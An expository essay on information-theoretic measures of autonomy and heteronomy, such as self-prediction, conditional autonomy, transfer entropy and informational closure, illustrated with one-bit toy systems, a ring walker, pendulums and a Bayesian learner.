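# Measuring autonomy and heteronomy by predictability

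## The question and the information theory it needs

Autonomy and heteronomy are opposite answers to the question of where a system's behaviour comes from. In the Greek roots of the words, an autonomous system follows its own law, and a heteronomous one follows the law of something else. Philosophers apply "autonomous" mostly to persons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* says that to be autonomous is "to be a law to oneself". Biologists and engineers also use the word for cells, insect colonies and robots. These don't make laws in any ordinary sense, so the people who study them need another account of what it means for behaviour to come from inside.

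One such account is based on prediction. An observer can forecast where the hands of a wound clock will be in a minute by looking at the clock, and looking at the weather doesn't improve the forecast. To forecast where a weathervane will point, it is more useful to look at the wind. On this account, the clock is autonomous to the extent that its next state can be predicted from its own past, and the weathervane is heteronomous to the extent that its next state can be predicted from the wind.

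*Hybrid Life* (2022) distinguishes two versions of the idea. The first is self-predictability, or how well a system's past predicts its future. The second is how much that past adds to a prediction already based on observations of the environment. If the environment carries the same information as the system, as it would if a second clock hung on the wall opposite the first, the system's past still predicts its future but adds nothing to that prediction. Nobody would call a clock self-governing in the philosophers' sense, so how predictive autonomy relates to personal autonomy is a further question, which the mathematics alone cannot settle.

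### From cybernetics to a measure

The formal work grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. The standard example is a cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that contains it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Autonomy* reproduces Maturana and Varela's definition of autonomy as the condition of "subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the organization". They held that machines that produce something other than themselves are not autonomous.

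Varela (1979), in *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, widened the class of autonomous systems to include those that do not make their own parts. An autonomous system needed organizational closure, meaning that its processes depend on one another to continue and together make up a recognizable unit. Varela glossed autonomy as "self-law" and opposed it to allonomy, "external law", which he equated with control. Whitaker (1998), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a dictionary of the theory's vocabulary, adds that a later book by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch apparently uses heteronomy as a synonym for allonomy. Varela kept to this programme for decades, later telling artificial life researchers that a satisfactory definition of the living was within reach, provided they put its autonomy at the centre (Varela, 1997).

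Closure in this sense is a strict yes-or-no property. By the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff's definition, given on Principia Cybernetica Web, understanding an autonomous system requires no reference to events outside it. Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, objected that autopoiesis and similar early notions made autonomous systems closed to information. Real organisms respond to what happens around them. Collier therefore treated autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how the system is organized and how it interacts with its environment.

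Four years later, Ay, Bertschinger, Jürgen Jost and Eckehard Olbrich proposed a unit for the degree of autonomy in a working paper circulated through the Santa Fe Institute. They remarked that a quantitative measure of autonomy, "surprisingly", seemed to be missing from the literature, and they offered a tentative one built from information theory. The journal version, *Autonomy* (2008), appeared in *BioSystems*, which in 1974 had published a computer model of autopoiesis by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe. The four tried their measure on that model, on simple automata, on an agent moving in space and on gliders, the small patterns that travel across the grid in the cellular automaton Game of Life.

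Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, counts this work among the formal approaches that Maturana and Varela strongly influenced. But the new measure needs a system, an environment and the probabilities of their states, and does not refer to membranes or self-production. This makes it easy to apply, but it also means that very unlifelike systems, even a single stored bit, can qualify as autonomous. Bertschinger (2009), in the short research report *Autonomy*, gave a practical motive for the project: engineers increasingly want technical systems to act autonomously, but the properties such systems require remain largely unknown. He also reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, still found no consensus on a rigorous definition of autonomy and compared a range of candidates.

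### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon devised information theory in 1948 to describe how much information gets from a sender to a receiver through a noisy communication channel. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *The Information Theory of Individuality* that the same mathematics applies when the sender is an organism in the past and the receiver is the same organism in the future. The theory then describes how much information about a system's present state is carried into its next state.

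The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

with the sum running over all the values. The logarithm to base 2 puts the result in bits. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to be uncertain about. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes to about 0.47 bits. Two separate fair coins, taken together as one variable with four equally likely outcomes, have a joint entropy H(X,Y) of 2 bits.

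Knowing one variable may reduce the uncertainty about another. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is what remains, on average, of the uncertainty about X once Y is known. Mutual information is the amount removed:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

When a fair coin is tossed, let X be the face on top and Y the face on the table. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has only two possible outcomes, so its joint entropy is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two coins tossed separately, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Values in between are common. If Y is instead a report of the toss by someone who gets it wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X remain after the report, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

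Mutual information is symmetric. Seeing the top face reduces uncertainty about the bottom face by as much as the reverse, so mutual information alone cannot show which variable influences the other. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. The two-headed coin is perfectly predictable, but its mutual information with any variable is 0 because there is no uncertainty to remove. Mutual information is therefore high only when one variable is uncertain and the other removes much of that uncertainty.

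### Two sources of information

A system's next state has at least two possible predictors, the system and its environment, and the analysis has to separate what each contributes. Conditional mutual information does part of this work. It is the number of bits that Y removes from the uncertainty about X when a third variable, Z, is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditioning on Z can make Y less informative about X. Let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y and Z be correct reports of it from two witnesses. Y alone gives 1 bit of information about X, but it adds nothing once Z is known, because Z already gives the result.

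Less intuitively, conditioning can also make Y more informative, even when Y alone gives no information about X. If Y and Z are independent fair coin tosses and X records whether they differ, knowing Y alone leaves the chance of a mismatch at one half, so I(X;Y) = 0. But once Z is known, Y determines X, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit.

The chain rule ties these quantities together. The information that Y and Z jointly hold about X is the information in one of them plus what the other adds:

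I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

For example, let X be the number of heads in two fair coin tosses, Y and Z. X is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so H(X) = 1.5 bits. Once Y is known, X has two equally likely values, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so Y provides 0.5 bits of information about X. Learning Z as well removes the remaining 1 bit.

Reading the coins in the opposite order gives the same total, but now the half bit goes to Z and the full bit to Y. The coins are alike, so the difference in credit comes entirely from the order of reading. The same choice of order arises with a system and its environment. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, treat the two orders as two ways of allocating the observed regularities, crediting either the system or the environment first.

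### The system-environment loop

The measures apply to a simple model in which a system and its environment affect each other. At each moment, the system is in some state S and the environment is in some state E. Their next states, S' and E', each depend on both S and E. For example, whether a room's heater runs in the next minute depends on its present setting and the room's temperature, and the next temperature depends on the present temperature and the heater.

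Krakauer and colleagues write the loop as two channels. One gives the probability of each next system state s' for every combination of present states s and e, and the other does the same for the environment. The model starts with a pair of states drawn from some probability distribution, then repeatedly applies both channels at once. The probability of a whole history is the probability of its starting pair multiplied by one factor from each channel at every step. Given the present pair, earlier states have no further effect on the next pair. Any randomness in one update is also independent of any randomness in the other, so a correlation between S' and E' can only come from the pair of states before them.

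This picture is widely used. Biehl notes that it includes partially observable Markov decision problems, a standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The picture assumes that someone has already distinguished the system from its environment, a distinction that *Autonomy* calls "seemingly innocent" in its abstract.

Entropies also depend on how often each state occurs, which depends on the system's surroundings as well as its mechanism. The same agent may therefore get different values in different tasks. Albantakis concludes that values computed from an agent's observed activity are not intrinsic properties of the agent.

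### Five one-bit systems

Real agents have too many states to work through by hand. The smallest systems that can differ in the relevant ways each have a single bit of state, 0 or 1, and so do their environments. Five such systems are enough to show most of what the measures do.

| System | Next state of the system | Next state of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bit | S' = S | a fresh fair coin toss |
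| Copier | S' = E | a fresh fair coin toss |
| Coin | a fair coin toss of its own | a fresh fair coin toss |
| Toggle | S' = S XOR E | a fresh fair coin toss |
| Clocks | S' = the opposite of S | E' = the opposite of E |

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the toggle flips when the environment's bit is 1 and stays the same when that bit is 0. In the first four cases, the system starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the environment. The system never affects the environment's tosses in these cases, so influence can only run from the environment to the system.

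Suppose the environment's first five tosses come out 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the system starts at 0. The memory bit stays at 0. The copier runs 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which is the environment's sequence one step late. The toggle runs 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Someone who records only the system can't tell the copier or the toggle from the coin, though the three rules have little in common.

Unlike the rest, the clocks have an environment with a regular pattern of its own. Both bits start at 0 or both start at 1, with equal probability, and both flip at every step, so they always agree. Only the starting phase is random. The run would be the same if each clock reversed the other's bit instead of its own, so watching the undisturbed pair cannot show which mechanism is at work.

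All five are limiting cases of an example that Krakauer and colleagues work through. Their system and environment each have the states +1 and −1, and, leaving out a constant bias, the probability of the next system state s' is

1 / (1 + exp(−2s'(αs + βe + γse))).

Here α is the strength of the system's dependence on its own state, β on the environment, and γ on the two in combination. With the other two at zero, a very large α gives the memory bit, a very large β gives the copier, and a very large γ gives the toggle. The toggle case takes +1 to stand for 0 and −1 for 1, which makes the product of s and e equivalent to XOR. With all three at zero, the system is the coin. For the clocks, both units need a very large negative α and must start in the same state.

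Moderate values give noisy versions of the same rules. At α = 1, for example, the system keeps its state about 88 times in 100. Krakauer and colleagues varied the three strengths in two kinds of environment. One was a fair coin, and the other repeated its last state about 98 times in 100.

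## Autonomy as predictability from one's own past

The simplest measure of a system's autonomy is the mutual information between its present state and its next one:

A* = I(S';S) = H(S') − H(S'|S).

Self-prediction measures how much observing a system helps one predict its next state. Albantakis also lists it as predictive information.

The environment does not appear in the formula, and that can mislead. A thermometer in a deep cellar shows nearly the same reading from one hour to the next, so its present reading is a good guide to the next one. But the steadiness belongs to the cellar. The first measure that the journal paper *Autonomy* proposes is conditional autonomy, which is what the system's state adds for an observer who already knows the environment:

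A = I(S';S|E) = H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E).

According to Albantakis, the measures rest on two notions, non-heteronomy and self-determination, and the formula has one term for each. First, the next state must remain uncertain when the environment is known, which makes H(S'|E) large. The thermometer fails this condition because its reading can be predicted from the cellar's temperature. Second, the system's own state must remove that uncertainty, which makes H(S'|S,E) small. A coin tumbling in a sealed box meets the first condition, since nothing outside the box predicts how it will land, but it fails the second because the face it showed before doesn't predict this either. In a deterministic system, S and E together determine S', so the subtracted term is 0 and A equals H(S'|E).

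### Which measure for which system

The choice between A and A* depends on how much the system can influence its environment. Ay and colleagues recommended A for a system that has no influence. The thermometer doesn't affect the cellar, so it cannot be the reason the two agree, and it is fair to credit the cellar with everything it can predict about the thermometer. For a system with full control over its environment, they recommended A*, which ignores the environment's history.

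The memory bit shows why if we attach a lamp that takes on the bit's state one step later. After the first step, the lamp always matches the bit, so an observer who has seen the lamp knows the bit's next state. H(S'|E) and A are then both 0, although A was 1 bit without the lamp. The bit works exactly as before, but A falls because the lamp's copy of its state counts as information from the environment. A* is 1 bit with or without the lamp, which is the sensible result.

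If the wire is reversed, the lamp stays on or off by itself and the system copies its next state from the lamp. A* is again 1 bit and A is again 0, but this time A gives the right answer, because the system only follows the lamp. Both arrangements produce the same record, two bits that always agree and never change, so someone who knows the wiring can pick the right measure, but not from the record alone.

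Under genomic determination, as Krakauer and colleagues call it, the observer attributes all dependence between successive system states to the system's own mechanisms of heredity, and A* measures this dependence. The environment then matters only to the extent that earlier states of the system have shaped it. Under environmental determination, the observer attributes as much as possible to the environment, and A measures the remaining dependence, which is attributed to the system.

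Both recommendations are for extreme cases, and most living things are somewhere in between. A bird, for example, builds a nest, which then affects what the bird does. A* may count the nest's influence as the bird's, while A may count the bird's influence as the nest's. According to the journal paper, when a system and its environment influence each other, it is ambiguous which of them caused the correlations. The paper offers a causal version of the measure for cases where the observer knows how the two interact.

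### The five one-bit systems

For the memory bit, copier, coin, toggle and clocks, every entropy in the two formulas is 0 or 1 bit. A* is the first column minus the second, and A is the third minus the fourth.

| System | H(S') | H(S'\|S) | H(S'\|E) | H(S'\|S,E) | A* | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
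| Toggle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clocks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are intuitive. The memory bit depends only on itself, so it scores one full bit on both measures. The copier scores zero because the environment determines its next state, and the coin scores zero because its next state is random. Noise lowers the values gradually. For example, a memory bit that keeps its state 88% of the time has an A* and an A of about 0.47 bits.

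The clocks have an A* of 1 and an A of 0. A is 0 because the clock on the opposite wall already reveals the phase. Which value is better depends on facts the table leaves out. An A of 0 understates a clock's autonomy if each clock has its own spring, while an A* of 1 overstates it if the opposite clock sends a signal that resets this one at every tick.

With the toggle, A instead exceeds A*, because XOR makes the system's state informative only to an observer who also knows the toss. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the intuition behind the two measures does not suggest this can happen. They call the situation complementary, or synergistic, because neither the system nor the environment predicts much without the other.

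An observer who starts with the toggle's state and then learns the toss also gains exactly 1 bit, so the bit could be attributed to the environment just as well as to the toggle's autonomy. The 2006 abstract on the measure recommended A for any system that cannot influence its environment, which includes the toggle. Apparently in response to this problem, the 2008 abstract adds a second condition, that the environment must not interact synergetically with the system, which rules out the toggle.

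### How far back to look

So far E has been the environment's latest state. The original proposal instead conditions on the environment's history, and the value of A can depend on how much of that history is included.

The simplest example is a delay line with two cells. At each step, the environment's newest bit enters the first cell, the bit that was there moves to the second, and the bit in the second drops out. If the environment's tosses are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the line holds 01 after the second toss, then 00, 10 and 11. Its next state is always the next toss followed by the bit now in the first cell.

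An observer who knows the latest toss is therefore missing one of the next state's two bits. The system's current state supplies it, so A is 1 bit. An observer who knows the latest two tosses can predict the whole next state from them alone, so A is 0. A* is 1 bit in both cases because it doesn't take the environment into account. For a line with ten cells, A is 9 bits given the latest toss and falls by one bit with each further toss the observer knows, reaching 0 at ten tosses.

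The decline can also be abrupt. Suppose the toggle always starts at 0. Its state then depends only on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and an observer who has missed a single toss can't tell which. A stays at 1 bit for any partial history and drops to 0 when the history is complete.

Papers number history length differently, which makes their values easy to misread. In the original paper and in Krakauer and colleagues, A₀ conditions on only the latest environment state, and A₁ on the latest two. Albantakis starts at 1, so her A₁ is the original A₀, and her A₄, which uses four past states, is the original A₃.

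### Whether memory of the environment counts

Using a longer history of the environment means treating the delay line's bit as not the system's own, even while the system stores it, because the bit came from outside. There is a decent argument for this. Two delay lines with the same inputs will always end up in the same state, so the inputs explain why a line reads 10. Albantakis agrees that it makes intuitive sense for an autonomous system not to be determined by the history of its environment.

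But her own results made her doubt that researchers should always discount memory. She evolved small simulated neural networks that steered agents along a path with signs for left and right turns. Given the last four readings of the agent's sensors, A was close to 0 when the signs had a fixed meaning and about 1 bit when their meaning changed from trial to trial. Albantakis thinks this bit is probably the meaning of the signs, which the agent had picked up earlier in the trial, and that A might fall to 0 if she included more past readings. Agents that could use remembered information would then get the same value as agents that didn't need to.

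She warns that if the environment's history is very long, A may reflect only random noise from the system's own units. Suppose the delay line keeps its two cells but takes each new bit from a coin toss inside the system. The environment's history, however long, then gives no information about the stored toss, so A stays at 1 bit. Both versions store and shift their bits in the same way, but with a long enough history, the line that records its surroundings has no autonomy while the line that records its own noise keeps 1 bit.

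Discounting memory can also lower the ordinary memory bit's A. The bit keeps its 1 bit of A because its starting state was independent of everything outside it. If a passer-by set the bit last year, and the history goes back far enough to include the passer-by, A is 0. Few states of any real organism would pass such a strict test, because its food, upbringing and genes all came from outside it.

Albantakis concludes that discounting memory may make sense for some aspects of autonomous behaviour, but not altogether, since memory gives a system autonomy from "the immediacy of the environment". This seems right, and it means that what A measures depends on the length of the history. With a short history, A measures independence from present surroundings, but with a long one it measures independence from everything the surroundings have ever supplied, which is a much stranger thing to want from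 an agent. The delay line also suggests why Bertschinger, in his 2009 report *Autonomy*, found autonomy and memory so closely related, since a system with no memory has nothing of its own to add to a prediction.

### Agents that move

Bertschinger and his co-authors used their test cases, including the simple automata and the moving agent, to explore two difficulties they had found in their analysis. One was where to draw the line between system and environment. The other was how to attribute control, by which they meant responsibility for observed effects.

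Both difficulties appear in an example simple enough to calculate by hand. A walker moves around a ring of four cells, one cell per step, with a fixed heading that is either clockwise or anticlockwise. Its starting cell and heading are random and independent of each other. The walker moves the same way in every row of the table below, and only the boundary of the system changes. In the first row, the environment is an unrelated coin toss.

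| System | Environment | A* | A, given the latest environment state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading and position | Coin toss | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | Position | 1 | 1 |
| Position | Heading | 1 | 2 |

Heading and position together have eight equally likely combinations, and each combination determines the next, which gives 3 bits. The last row is odder. Someone who knows the walker's current position but not its heading can narrow the next position from four cells to two, so A* is 1 bit. For someone who already knows the heading, learning the current position determines the next one exactly, so A is 2 bits. By this measure, the walker's position is more autonomous than its heading, even though the heading determines which way the walker moves.

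The middle row matters most for attributing control. The walker's latest position gives no information about its heading, so A is 1 bit. Two successive positions reveal the heading. If the walker was in cell 1 and is now in cell 2, it is going clockwise, and A drops to 0. The delay line's A also fell from 1 bit to 0 when the observer learned one more environment state, but that was because the environment had written the bit into the system. The walker instead writes the bit into its environment, as an animal does when it leaves tracks. Since the heading controls the position and the position has no effect on the heading, this is a case for A*, which remains at 1 bit.

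### Frozen systems, rocks and pendulums

Both measures give an autonomy of 0 to a system that never changes, even though its past predicts its future perfectly. This is because the system, like the two-headed coin, has no entropy.

One can defend this result. A frozen system can be predicted without observing it, so its present state adds no information. The measures quantify how much a system's state narrows down the possible outcomes, and a frozen system has only one. Still, this departs from the plain idea of predictability, so a description of A* as a measure of how predictable a system is should add that it also measures how varied the system is.

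The memory bit is a problem for this defence, because it never changes during a run either. Its A* is 1 bit only because the calculation covers many runs, half of which start at 0 and half at 1. Someone who computes frequencies from one long record of a single memory bit will find no entropy and conclude that A* is 0. A rock's A* also depends on the runs considered. It is 0 if the rock lies in the same place in every run. If the rock is equally likely to be in any of sixteen squares of a field, and stays where it is, A* is 4 bits, and so is A, provided nothing else in the field reveals its position. The rock is the same in both cases, but the observer has a different set of possibilities in mind.

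A pendulum is harder to dismiss because it moves. A frictionless one can be described by four phases: at the left, swinging right, at the right, and swinging left. Each phase leads to the next whatever the weather, so if the starting phase is random, both measures equal 2 bits. A finer description with 1,024 equally likely phases raises this to 10 bits, ten times what Albantakis found in her agents that had to keep track of changing signs. Friction eventually brings a real pendulum to rest at the lowest point of its swing, and its autonomy then falls to 0.

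The description also affects how much of the past is needed for prediction. If the record shows only whether the pendulum is left, centre or right, it reads centre half the time without showing which way the pendulum will go next, so A* is 1 bit. Including the previous position settles the direction and raises the self-prediction to 1.5 bits, the whole entropy of the record. Krakauer and colleagues treat a system as a sufficient predictor of its future when its earlier states add nothing to its present one. The recorded position alone fails that test, but position together with direction of swing passes.

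This counts against the measures if one hopes that they will pick out living things. Ay and colleagues raised the "ambitious issue" of autonomy as a defining concept of life, but a measure that is high for a pendulum can't define life on its own. Krakauer and colleagues accept that more is needed and want the machinery behind an individual to be robust or error-correcting, as when an organism monitors its internal state and keeps deviations small. They say that this self-preserving quality allows a useful distinction between biological and merely physical phenomena. A frictionless pendulum lacks this quality, because after a push it swings wider from then on, with no tendency to return to its old swing.

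Other researchers include survival in the definition itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. A rock may be as warm as the air around it, and so carry information about the weather, but it would last just as long without that correlation, so none of this information would be semantic. Collier likewise ties autonomy to viability and expects autonomous systems to accommodate the unexpected. For Di Paolo and Iizuka, in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, an autonomous system results from processes that sustain themselves and constitute an identity under precarious circumstances, whereas the rock and the pendulum don't have to do anything to remain what they are.

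Di Paolo and Iizuka add that such a system may pass through different modes, from committed coping to open susceptibility to external demands. This creates a different kind of problem for A, because an animal that is absorbed in a task at one time and responsive to every noise at another could have a high A in the first period and a low A in the second. An average over both periods would describe neither. The low value also would not show that the animal had stopped being an autonomous system in their sense.

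Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo's distinction between behavioural and constitutive autonomy helps to clarify the disagreement. They observe that people who work with the behavioural notion tend to play down the difference between artificial and biological agents, while people who work with the constitutive notion treat it as absolute. A and A* can be computed from a series of states alone, such as a record of movements, which doesn't show whether the thing that moves also maintains itself. But Albantakis notes that some of the measures could also be applied to a description of an organism's self-maintaining processes. If the states were the concentrations of a cell's chemicals, A would measure how much the cell's past chemistry helps predict its later chemistry, though the pendulum would still score 2 bits.

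## Heteronomy as predictability from another system

An observer who knows the wind can predict fairly well where a weathervane will point, which on the predictive account makes the vane heteronomous. At least three quantities could measure this. Total predictability, I(S';E), is the number of bits the wind provides about the vane's next position to someone who looks at nothing else. Information flow, J = I(S';E|S), is the number of bits the wind adds for someone who has already looked at the vane. Non-heteronomy, H(S'|E), is the uncertainty about the vane's next position that remains for someone who knows the wind, so higher values mean less heteronomy.

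Most researchers outside the work on autonomy use the term "transfer entropy" for information flow. Neuroscientists use it to find which way information travels between brain regions. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions uses in AI, such as tracing influence between the units of a neural network.

The three quantities have these values, in bits, for the one-bit systems:

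| System | Total predictability, I(S';E) | Information flow, J | Non-heteronomy, H(S'\|E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toggle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clocks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Total predictability and non-heteronomy add up to 1 in every row because their sum is the entropy of the next state, H(S'), which is 1 bit for all five systems. When H(S') differs from 1 bit, both can be low or both high. A frozen system has 0 bits of each. A system with two bits, one that copies the environment and one that keeps its random starting value, has 1 bit of each. This system is as heteronomous as the copier and as non-heteronomous as the memory bit, so neither figure means much unless it is compared with H(S').

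Information flow differs from total predictability for the toggle and the clocks. The toss determines at every step whether the toggle flips, but someone who sees only the tosses learns nothing about the toggle's next state, so total predictability is 0 and only J reflects the environment's influence. Each clock's next state can be predicted from the opposite clock, but also from its own state, so J is 0. J would still be 0 if each clock reversed the other's bit, even though the opposite clock would then cause all of its changes. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) warns that predictive transfer and causal effect are not generally interchangeable.

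*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) suggests comparing the information that the agent's state gives about the environment's next state, I(E';S), with the information that the environment's state gives about the agent's next state, I(S';E). For the copier, these values are 0 and 1 bit, as they should be. For the memory bit with a lamp that copies it, both values are 1 bit, although the lamp has no effect on the memory bit. For the toggle, both values are 0 bits, although the environment flips it half the time.

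### Where the uncertainty goes

An observer who knows nothing of the present faces H(S') bits of uncertainty about the next state. Looking at the system removes A*, its self-prediction, and looking at the environment as well removes J. Whatever is left is noise, which neither source can predict. This gives a complete budget:

H(S') = A* + J + H(S'|S,E).

An observer who starts with the environment divides the same total differently:

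H(S') = I(S';E) + A + H(S'|S,E).

In the first budget, the whole bit counts as self-prediction for the memory bit and the clocks, and as information flow for the copier and the toggle. In the second, the clocks' bit counts toward the environment and the toggle's toward the system. The coin's bit is noise in both.

Non-heteronomy is everything in the second budget except I(S';E), so it includes both conditional autonomy and noise. Independence from another system is therefore only part of autonomy. The coin and the memory bit each have 1 bit of non-heteronomy, but subtracting the noise gives A = 1 for the memory bit and A = 0 for the coin.

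Most systems are partly predictable from their own past, partly predictable from other systems, and partly random. Suppose a diner chooses between soup and salad each day. Half the time, at random, he repeats his last order, and otherwise he copies the order he has just heard from the next table, where strangers choose at random. His next order has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing his last order removes 0.19 bits, and also knowing the strangers' order removes another 0.31. The remaining 0.5 bits are noise from his random choice between repeating and copying.

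If the observer asks about the strangers first, the credit is reversed, as it was for the two coin tosses. The strangers then account for 0.19 bits and the diner's last order for 0.31. The strangers' share of his behaviour is therefore either 0.19 or 0.31 bits, depending on the reading of heteronomy. His non-heteronomy is 0.81 bits, most of which is noise.

The budget also depends on how much of the system's past the observer uses. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines transfer entropy using a stretch of past states from both the source and the recipient. If the recipient's stretch is too short, information that the recipient already held can appear to come from outside.

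J can be positive between two systems that don't affect each other. Suppose two separate pendulums have the same period and start a quarter of a cycle apart, and each one's position is recorded only as left, centre or right. When the first is at the centre, its recorded position doesn't show which way it is moving, but the second is then at one end of its swing, and which end it is at shows the first's direction. J from the second pendulum to the first is therefore 0.5 bits. If the observer also knows the first pendulum's previous position, J drops to 0.

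### Closure, and systems that predict their environment

When J is 0, the system is informationally closed. As Albantakis recounts, Bertschinger and Olbrich proposed J to measure how far a system is from this condition. "Closed" has a stronger meaning in cybernetics. Principia Cybernetica Web's *CLOSED SYSTEM* gives Krippendorff's definition, by which a closed system's behaviour is "entirely explainable from within". The coin has a J of 0, but nothing within it explains how it will land. A system closed in Krippendorff's sense would need to have neither noise nor information flow, leaving self-prediction as the only term in the budget. Krippendorff also calls systems closed to information "independent" and keeps "autonomous" for systems closed to organization.

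Any system that is independent of its environment is informationally closed. A stone on the seabed, for example, is closed with respect to the stock market. Albantakis calls closure trivial in such cases, where I(S';E) is 0. The memory bit and the coin are both trivially closed. The clocks' closure is not trivial, since each clock's state carries a full bit about the other's next state but adds nothing to what the other's own state already provides.

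Non-trivial informational closure measures the interesting kind. It is the information the environment has about the system's next state, minus the information that flows in:

I(S';E) − J = A* − A.

The two sides are equal because both budgets have the same total, as Krakauer and colleagues show. A commuter who has memorized the train timetable would score highly, because the timetable on the station wall predicts when she will walk onto the platform but adds nothing for someone who already knows what she remembers. The hope is that the measure will detect such a model of the environment without anyone having to find it inside the system. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) goes further and equates a process's level of consciousness with its degree of non-trivial closure.

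Closure of this kind would also answer part of Collier's complaint that early theories shut autonomous systems off from information, because a non-trivially closed system carries information about its surroundings. But Collier also wants autonomous systems to cope with the unexpected. When a system responds to something it could not have predicted, its J is above 0 at that moment, so complete closure is a poor ideal for an organism.

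The measure is negative whenever A exceeds A*. It is −1 bit for the toggle and −0.12 bits for the diner, and it is unclear what a negative amount of modelling would be. Albantakis points out that a high value does not guarantee a low information flow, and she recommends the measure as a complement to J. The memory bit with a lamp attached has an A* of 1 and an A of 0, which gives it 1 bit of non-trivial closure. If the measure detects modelling, this implies that the bit is modelling the lamp, although it is the lamp that copies the bit.

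### A learner that never closes

Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tested the measure on a system that undoubtedly models its environment. Their learner observes a series of independent random outcomes, such as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and updates its beliefs about the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It stores these beliefs as a running count of each outcome, added to starting counts that represent prior experience. Its dynamics are therefore those of a tally counter, and nothing in the tally refers to beliefs. With enough tosses, the learner's estimate approaches the true bias, and a useful measure of modelling should detect this.

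Non-trivial closure passes this check when the calculation includes all past tosses. Biehl and Kanai show that it equals the entropy of the count minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin, it is 0 after one toss and 0.5 bits after two, when the number of heads can be 0, 1 or 2. It is 0.81 bits after three tosses and about 3.4 after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit as more counts become possible. The exception is a coin with heads on both sides. The learner soon predicts that coin almost perfectly, but the learner's non-trivial closure stays at 0 because neither the tosses nor the count has any entropy.

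Information flow, meanwhile, doesn't fall. Every toss of the fair coin adds 1 bit to the prediction of the next count, so the learner never becomes informationally closed. The original idea, which Biehl and Kanai quote, was that cognitive systems reduce the flow of information from the environment by modelling it. The learner's model can't do this, because knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help predict the next toss, and the learner has to record each toss to keep its count. A model can only help predict an environment that has regularities from one step to the next, like the train timetable.

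J also doesn't capture the sense in which the learner does become less dependent on what it sees. Suppose it starts with a count of one head and one tail. If the first toss is heads, its estimate of the chance of heads jumps from 50% to 67%. If the estimate is still near 50% by the hundredth toss, that toss moves it by about half a percentage point. Both tosses contribute the same 1 bit, because J measures only which of two ways the count changed, not how much the change affects the estimate.

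The amount of history matters here as much as it did for A. If the calculation includes only the latest toss, the formula that Biehl and Kanai derive for the learner never gives a positive value, and for a fair coin it falls towards −1 bit. The same learner's score can therefore be positive and growing or increasingly negative, depending on how much history is included. Biehl and Kanai hoped that the latest-toss version, computed for individual sequences, might show how much the learner had just learned. In general it can't, because it gives the same value for the same tosses whether the learner starts with a thousand heads and a thousand tails or with one of each, even though a few tosses hardly change the first learner's prediction and change the second's a lot.

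### Doing different things in the same environment

Non-heteronomy can also be used to define action. Biehl begins his thesis with an old puzzle. An agent is supposed to make things happen, but if the laws of physics already determine everything that happens, the agent seems to have nothing left to do. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani accept that no agent can do anything beyond what the laws produce. They look instead for events that no observer in the agent's surroundings could have predicted.

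Their definition compares two possible histories of a small universe. If everything outside the agent is the same in both histories at one moment, and the agent in one history differs from its counterpart in the other at the next moment, then each agent has performed an action. An observer in the environment could not have predicted which action would occur, because the observer is also in the same state in both histories. Even an observer who once knew of a difference between the two agents must have forgotten it by then. Sunrises are not actions on this view, because people understand the mechanism and can predict them.

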